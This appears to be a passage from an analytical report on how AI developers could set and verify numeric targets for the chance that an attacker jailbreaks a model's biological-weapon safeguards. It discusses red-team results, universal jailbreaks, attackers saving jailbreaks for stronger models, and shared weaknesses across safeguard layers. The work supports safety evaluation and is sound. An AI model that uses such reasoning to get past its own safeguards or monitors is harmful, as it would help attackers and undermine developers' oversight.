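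The review also objected that the assessment modelled terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. Terrorists adapt, as the National Academies noted, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they look for targets they are likely to hit. The committee recommended against using the assessment in its present form. DHS replied that parts of the review strayed far from the committee's task of examining the method and that its scientists could not readily act on them.

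The complaint about needless detail does not apply to Righetti's model, which has only six inputs, but the complaint about adversaries does. The formula for b multiplies the number of attackers by their chance of success and the deaths per success, and Brown and Cox criticise almost exactly this product. They accept event trees and F-N curves for random hazards such as earthquakes, but not for people who study the defences before choosing what to do.

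One of their examples shows how this can make a sensible-looking decision wrong. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without a defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or split its budget and cut the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Under a conventional analysis, the defender spends the whole budget on B because that plan looks more attractive to the attacker. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

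People who attack with the help of AI can do this kind of research with little effort, because they can try a jailbreak before committing to anything. Suppose 100 people a year would attack if they found a jailbreak, each has a 1% chance of finding one, and those who fail give up. One attack a year then goes ahead with the model's help. A later count of serious attempts would find only that one attacker. Multiplying that count by a tested bypass rate of 1% would make the risk look 100 times too low, because the count leaves out the 99 who gave up.

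Defenders can also misjudge a weakness if they overlook differences among attackers. In an invented record that Brown and Cox use, attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so A looks like the bigger weakness. But both elite and ordinary attackers succeed more often with B. Elite attackers succeed 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while ordinary attackers succeed 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. Type A has the better overall record only because elite attackers mostly chose it. If the defender blocks A and elite attackers switch to B, their success rate nearly doubles. A developer could misread jailbreak logs in the same way if skilled users favour one kind of jailbreak and novices another.

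### When better help attracts more attackers

The number of attackers may depend on b. In the invented example with 100 attackers a year, a cap of 20 added deaths allows a b of 1 in 1,000. Suppose that the number of attackers would double if the model had no safeguards, and that the increase is proportional to b.

When b is 1 in 1,000, the model attracts an extra 0.1 attackers a year. Hardly any of them get past the safeguards, but if they go ahead anyway, they have the ordinary 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. That adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year and brings the total to 30. The total returns to 20 only if b falls to about 1 in 1,500.

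That is a modest correction, but it assumes that people judge the safeguards accurately. If a model becomes famous for its knowledge of biology, the number of attackers might double however good its safeguards are. The extra 100 attackers would then add 10,000 deaths a year without getting any forbidden help, and no value of b could meet the cap. Koessler and colleagues propose asking whether the harm would have happened without the model, and these deaths count under that test. They also suggest that a limit might cover only harm that stems directly from the model, which could exclude these deaths. A developer has to decide whether to count them before it does the calculation.

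The effect can also work in a developer's favour. In the example with plans A and B, an attack is certain if the attacker can't research either plan. If the attacker can find out in advance whether each would work, the chance of an attack falls to 72%, because the attacker sometimes learns that both would fail. Brown and Cox conclude that credible evidence of strong defences can deter attacks. Publishing safeguard test results might do the same, provided the results are good and the details don't help anyone find a jailbreak.

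### What defenders of the calculation can say

Brown and Cox still want analysts to consider what an attacker might learn, and then choose the defence whose worst expected result is least bad over the whole range of possibilities. For b, this means setting the target for the largest plausible number of attackers. If the plausible range is Righetti's 90% range, the target is the same as under the 95th-percentile rule, 1 in 3,050 for a cap of 100. The drawback is that b then depends heavily on where the range ends, since doubling the largest number that counts as plausible halves b.

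Adversarial risk analysis goes further by modelling the attacker's decisions explicitly. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes an application to piracy in which a shipowner chooses defences, the pirates decide whether to attack, and the owner responds. The model does not assume that either side knows everything the other knows. Jailbreaking has a similar structure, since the developer builds safeguards, attackers look for a way through, and the developer repairs the safeguards or bans accounts. Such an analysis could help estimate how attackers would shift from one AI model to another, but it would still need a starting figure for how many people want to kill on this scale.

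Ezell, whose work with colleagues had defended the multiplication formula, replied to the 2011 article that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They also dismissed Ezell's example of a US military system for predicting political crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. An evaluation had found that a naive model could come close to that standard largely by predicting that each country would stay as it was, which misses every new conflict. Forecasts of epidemic terrorism based on the historical record are open to the same criticism, because a forecast of "no attack this year" has always been right so far but would miss the first attack.

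Brown and Cox also claim that expert forecasts of political conflict tend to be slightly worse than random guesses, citing a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and colleagues as evidence that forecasting shows promise even without close precedents. Both can be right, because the later research concerned selected forecasters and careful procedures, which is why the reviewers included superforecasters. But that record comes from questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a comparable record on events that may happen once a century.

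The critics' best examples are about dividing a budget between targets, where attackers' ability to switch targets can reverse the answer. This is less of a problem for a cap on deaths from one model, because knowing that a developer aims for a b of 1 in 3,050 doesn't tell anyone how to get past its safeguards. Switching still matters when attackers can move to a weaker model, and a fixed N is hard to defend. The objections are a good reason to use a range of values for N and to test safeguards against people who adapt, but a weaker reason to abandon the arithmetic, because a developer that refuses to estimate N still releases a model with some value of b.

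### Asking for the total instead

Another objection is that multiplying guesses is a poor substitute for judgement. Experts could study a model and directly estimate how many deaths it would add, instead of estimating the number of attackers, their chance of success and the deaths per success. They could allow for things that multiplication leaves out, such as copycats after a successful attack or governments tightening controls after a near miss. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, multiplying their answers may only hide the disagreement behind the modeller's own assumptions.

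This objection weakens the target less than it might seem to, because a developer can divide the cap by a direct estimate of added deaths as easily as by a product of several estimates. Breaking the total into parts is still useful because experts are often more likely to interpret a narrow question the same way, and outsiders can see which input a company has chosen too generously. Murray and colleagues add that errors in explicit numbers can be useful. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers know they have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute.

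Righetti's reviewers answered both the narrow questions and the overall one. Several gave an overall judgement that differed from the product of their narrow answers, but the two were mostly close. This is only mild evidence that the two methods agree, because the reviewers saw the product before giving their overall judgement. A better test would ask one group the overall question and another group the narrow ones.

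### A precedent from laboratory accidents

Scientists have already argued publicly over a calculation like this one. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger from experiments that create potential pandemic viruses. They multiplied the rate of accidental infections in high-security laboratories by the chance that an infection would spread widely and by the number of people a pandemic could kill. They got a 700-fold range, from 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work.

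Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done such experiments in Rotterdam, published his own calculation in 2015. He accounted for his laboratory's particular precautions and concluded that an escape leading to further infections would take billions of years on average. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures implied a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two sides differed by a factor of at least 100,000. Lynn Klotz, a biosecurity researcher, published a critique of Fouchier's arithmetic the same year. Righetti cites their exchange, and a similar one about nuclear terrorism, as a warning that experts can reach very different conclusions from similar models.

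No adversary was trying to cause these accidents, and the laboratories had records of past infections. The disagreement came largely from different judgements about how well layers of protection would work together, which nobody had tested. Setting a jailbreak target requires the same kind of judgement whenever a developer multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards, and it also requires an estimate of human intentions.

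The US government paused funding for some of the experiments in October 2014 and commissioned a large risk assessment. The assessment focused on comparing the risks of different experiments because the absolute risks were too uncertain. When the government lifted the pause in 2017, it required expert review of each proposal and set no numerical limit on expected deaths.

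## Testing whether a safeguard meets the target

A developer with a target for b, the chance that one attacker gets past the safeguards, still has to show that its model meets it. The obvious way is to hire people to play the attackers. Suppose n testers each make a full attempt of the kind a real attacker would make, and none gets through. If the true bypass probability is b, the chance of this result is (1 − b)ⁿ. The developer can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of b that makes the result less than 5% likely. At the boundary,

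(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − b) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small b, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, which leaves

**b is below about 3/n**

If none of n testers gets through a safeguard, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a safeguard meets a 1% target therefore takes about 300 testers with no successes. A 0.01% target takes about 30,000, and a one-in-a-million target takes about 3 million. If one tester gets through, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and a 1% target takes about 475 testers.

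Clymer and colleagues treat two weeks as the minimum for a serious attempt. At two weeks each, 300 testers would put in nearly 12 years of work, and 3 million would put in about 115,000 years. Waiting for 300 real attackers instead would take almost 60 years, because Righetti's best guesses imply about five a year.

The testers also have to be independent. If 300 people work in 30 teams of ten and each team shares everything it learns, the developer effectively has closer to 30 testers, and a clean result shows only that b is below about 10%.

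### What recent tests measured

Most expert tests measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, because the experts nearly always find one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that over two years, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. The time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models, both tested on biological misuse. The testers exploited an already public weakness in the earlier model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one.

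Biology is also among the best-defended areas. Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak tests, said in December 2025 that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a developer can't use a test result for one hazard to show that it meets a target for another.

In July 2026, Fortune reported that the institute's testers had still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI had given them access that ordinary users lack, which probably sped up the work. OpenAI then worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

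Later that month, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for the same model, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Both results can be right, because the British testers had better access and worked on an earlier state of the safeguards, and FAR.AI was looking for a jailbreak that worked in every domain it tested. But a developer that could choose its test would look much safer with FAR.AI's than with the British one.

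Developers also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic ran bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026 and compared the results with those of an automated attack system, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers for both. Replacing the classifiers this often makes large samples hard to collect. If 300 testers are split equally among three generations, only 100 test each one, and if none of them succeeds, the result supports a b of 3% instead of 1%. A developer can pool the results only if it has reason to think the safeguards never got weaker. To know n, it also has to count the people who tried and gave up.

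In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In the discussion of cyberattacks, it reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. That is good news, but failing to find a jailbreak puts a limit on b only if we also know how many people searched and how hard they tried.

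### Why hours and success rates are not b

To estimate b from expert hours, a developer needs to know how much slower attackers are than the experts. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts but gives no figure. If novices took ten times as long, the experts' 7 hours would become 70, and most people prepared to spend three months on an attack would get through, so b would be near 100%. If they took a thousand times as long, they would need 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work. Almost nobody would get through, so b would be near zero.

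The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak also falls when experts get better tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies, whose team relies on expert hours, calls them a "pretty rough metric".

Success rates per attempt have a different problem, which is that they can be much lower than the share of people who eventually succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public jailbreaking contests, gives one set of totals for 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of those messages, 2.8% succeeded, but 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once.

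If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a participant would almost certainly succeed within a few hundred messages. The average participant sent about 1,260, yet only 26% of participants ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. Some participants probably sent only a few messages, and some were much better at it than others. Neither percentage is b, because an attacker would need much more than one successful message over a whole project.

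Gray Swan also publishes a benchmark for biological misuse, on which the chance of a break within one attempt was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If these were values of b, both models would miss even the loosest target above, 2.2%. The true b could be higher or lower, because the benchmark does not cover a whole project. Indexes that also measure other aims are even less reliable as estimates of b. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a score that combines five tests and rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

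Counting jailbreaks does not help much either, because some unlock a minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of dangerous help. When Anthropic proposed a severity scale, it noted that the industry had not agreed on one. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), this scale rates a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Such ratings would help a developer decide which successes count towards b.

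A jailbroken model might also give worse answers, in which case a successful jailbreak in testing would overstate the danger. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, covers the evidence on both sides. When researchers at ETH Zurich made a model refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke it, its accuracy fell by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found that this loss had nearly vanished in newer models, and Gleave concludes that developers should not rely on it. Clymer and colleagues would avoid having to assume how much worse the answers get by grading each one from 0, for no help, to 1, for help as good as the unsafeguarded model's.

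### Do testers resemble attackers?

Testers are usually better at jailbreaking than the people they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their safety case, which considers novice attackers with less than $30,000 to spend. The red team must be more competent than these attackers on average, have comparable resources and be well rewarded. Testers also don't risk arrest and can ask colleagues for help without arousing suspicion.

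If 300 expert testers all fail to jailbreak the model, 300 novices would probably fail too. But if 60 of the experts succeed, the result is hard to interpret, because b for novices could be 10% or 0.01%. The developer could then recruit testers with the skills of likely attackers, but it would have to either stop them from copying an expert's published jailbreak or let them copy it and count the result.

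Testers have less time than the most persistent attackers. If a test shows a 1% chance of getting through the safeguard in two weeks, and that chance stays the same in every later two-week period, someone who keeps trying for six months has a 12% chance. The true figure could be lower if attackers run out of ideas, or higher if they learn as they go.

The larger difference is that far more people use the model after release than take part in a test. Suppose one person in 100,000 would find a particular universal jailbreak. A test with 300 people has a 0.3% chance of uncovering it. If a million curious users try the model after release, about ten will find it, and only one has to post it online for others to use it. A test of separate individuals can therefore measure b correctly for people who work alone but miss the shared jailbreaks that most attackers would use to get through.

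### Jailbreaks that attackers are saving

Testers may also be compared with the wrong attackers. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that skilled people may be holding back their strongest jailbreaks, because using one makes the developer more likely to notice and fix it, and because waiting gives them a more capable model to misuse.

In the essay's model, a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a wait of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). The value of using it starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the model's capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting is

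**U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)**

and the attacker does best by waiting

**Δ = h/ln 2 − τ**

or by using the jailbreak at once if this is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as a doubling time. Any jailbreak with a half-life above about three months is then worth saving. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months. The jailbreak has by then only a 47% chance of working but is worth four times as much, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. Secret flaws in ordinary software last about five years on one estimate that the essay cites, and a jailbreak that durable would be worth saving for almost seven.

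The argument fits well-funded groups that want money or intelligence. It fits a lone person who wants to start an epidemic less well, since that person is unlikely to have a stock of jailbreaks or to plan around AI companies' release schedules. It is also weaker for models that are already dangerous enough to be worth attacking, and only those models need a strict target. The essay's second point is stronger. Many capable people have no interest in jailbreaking today because the models are too weak for their purposes. These people will not appear in any sample taken today, so a value of b measured now may be too low once they start.

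### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers have long known that testing alone is not a practical way to verify very low failure rates. For example, the American limit for aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets this limit would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft.

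In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nobody has other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By February 2026, Anthropic had gone six months without a highly effective public universal jailbreak. On that reasoning alone, the odds of going another six were only about even.

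Aviation regulators rely on more than tests. They prohibit designs in which any single failure, however improbable, could cause a catastrophe, so critical systems have backups. Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the known rates of the parts. Most software failures come from design mistakes, so instead of a calculated failure rate, regulators require more rigorous development the worse the consequences of a mistake would be. The billion-hour figure for a new aircraft is therefore partly inferred from its design, and nobody has measured it directly.

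AI developers can show much less from the design of their systems. An engineer can show that two hydraulic lines do not run through the same part of the wing, but nobody can yet inspect a classifier and show that no wording will get past it. Developers can still make a few design arguments. Removing dangerous material from the training data may make a model less useful to attackers, which lowers the uplift instead of b. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work but says it is unclear how precisely it can target harmful knowledge. Keeping a model's weights private also stops attackers from simply removing the safeguards.

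### Testing layers separately

Testing each layer of a safeguard separately might require far fewer people than testing the whole system. Suppose a classifier lets through 1 attacker in 100, and account bans and identity checks each let through 1 in 10. If the three fail independently, multiplying these rates shows that an attacker gets past all of them 1 time in 10,000. Testing the whole system to that standard takes 30,000 people. Testing the layers separately takes about 300 for the classifier and 30 for each of the others, or 360 in all.

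Now suppose that 1 attacker in 200 has a method that defeats all three layers. The overall b is then about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the product. The separate tests would not reveal this, because each layer could still have the same failure rate as before, even though the same people now get past all three.

A developer can look for shared weaknesses by running every attack against all layers and recording which attacks each layer misses. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the classifier misses 10 and the account monitoring misses 100. If the misses are independent, about one attack should get past both. If eight do, attacks get past both layers eight times as often as they would if the misses were independent. This test can detect large overlaps with relatively few attacks, but showing that an overlap is as rare as 1 in 10,000 still takes about 30,000, so most of the saving in test attacks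 disappears. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written versions of a program and assuming that they would not fail together.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, but they don't multiply failure rates to combine the results. In their main test, the developer doesn't ban anyone, but tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Testers get the added time only when the system would have caught their request, so the score reflects whether a method that fools the classifier also avoids the ban, which multiplying the two failure rates would hide.

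A layer can also be missing altogether. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not screen conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The classifiers could have scored perfectly in tests while those conversations went unscreened. Aviation engineers call a fault latent if it stays hidden until something else goes wrong, and American rules now require manufacturers to eliminate the most serious latent faults as far as practical. An AI developer can look for similar faults by sending harmless test requests through every route by which people reach the model and checking that each layer responds.

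### What a developer can show instead

A small test can still support a modest bound. If 20 strong testers each spend 100 hours and all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 7 such experts would succeed in that time. This is reassuring because most attackers are weaker than these testers. The developer can then use the 100 hours to estimate how many attackers would give up, without claiming to have measured b.

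Public jailbreaks are easier to count than secret ones, and the rule of three can be applied to the time that passes without one. If none appears in six months, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than six appear a year on average. That bound is weak, but it is useful if the developer fixes jailbreaks quickly. If six appear in a year and each stays open for a week, the model is exposed for 42 days and b is about 12%. The developer would have to close each one within about 32 hours to meet the UK point's limit of 8 days a year, and within about 12 hours to meet the 3-day limit for a cap of 100 expected deaths. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its safeguards against new jailbreaks every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice.

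Fixing a reported jailbreak can leave similar ones working. Stanislav Fort, a former Anthropic and Google DeepMind researcher whom Kahn quotes, said that patching the British institute's findings "only closes those specific attack instances". A developer's claim about repair speed is more convincing if outsiders then test the repair with close variants of the same attack.

Monitoring after release catches some of what the tests missed. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Its threat report for December 2025 to August 2026 describes disrupting misuse in seven areas, including biology (Anthropic, 2026). These cases are direct evidence about real attackers, which no red team can supply. But they include only the people Anthropic caught, so a fall in cases could mean that there are fewer attackers or that they are hiding better.

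Developers also keep changing the safeguards, so a test at launch soon goes out of date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to stop it from rejecting legitimate questions, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may not have helped any attacker, but the earlier tests could not show that. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Most scores barely moved between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A refusal benchmark like this cannot measure b, but a change in its scores can show that a developer needs to measure b again.

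Outside reviewers can check all of this, but the developer largely sets the limits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to fix the flaws, and don't guarantee a fix. Researchers without a contract may break a company's terms of use by testing, and legal protections for people who look for software flaws often exclude jailbreaks. To confirm that a safeguard meets its target, a reviewer needs the number of testers, the hours each spent, and a record of every attempt, including failures.

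### Which targets a test could confirm now

The table applies the rule of three to the targets worked out earlier, assuming that every tester fails and works for two weeks.

| Limit for one model | Target for b | Testers | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK point, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 45 | 135 | 5 |
| 100 expected deaths a year, from medians | 1 in 120 | 360 | 14 |
| 100 expected deaths a year, from means | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 58 |
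| 100 expected deaths a year, 95th percentile | 1 in 3,050 | 9,150 | 350 |
| UK line, checked only at 10,000 deaths | 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 | 1,040 |
| 1 expected death a year, from means | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 5,800 |
| UK line, at its binding point | 1 in 580,000 | 1.7 million | 67,000 |

A large developer could afford to test any target down to 1 in 500, since 1,500 testers at an assumed $5,000 each would cost $7.5 million. Gray Swan had 4,508 participants, so a crowd of that size exists. If that many people made serious, independent attempts and all failed, b would be below about 1 in 1,500. Testing the 95th-percentile target would take twice as many again. That is conceivable, but the developer would have to keep the safeguards unchanged while thousands of people finished their attempts.

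A developer that can pay for the test may still fail it, since expert teams have kept finding universal jailbreaks. No developer appears to have published a trial in which hundreds of people with the skills of likely attackers each spent weeks trying to get a whole project's worth of help. Until someone runs one, it is unconfirmed whether any safeguard meets even the 1-in-45 target. Passing would also cover only people who work alone, so the developer would still have to show that public jailbreaks work for no more than a few days a year.

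Testing a target of 1 in 9,000 or lower would take far more testers than a company could organise, and automated attackers would not make up the shortfall. A developer can run millions of them, but copies of one system tend to try the same things, so a million failed attacks may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.
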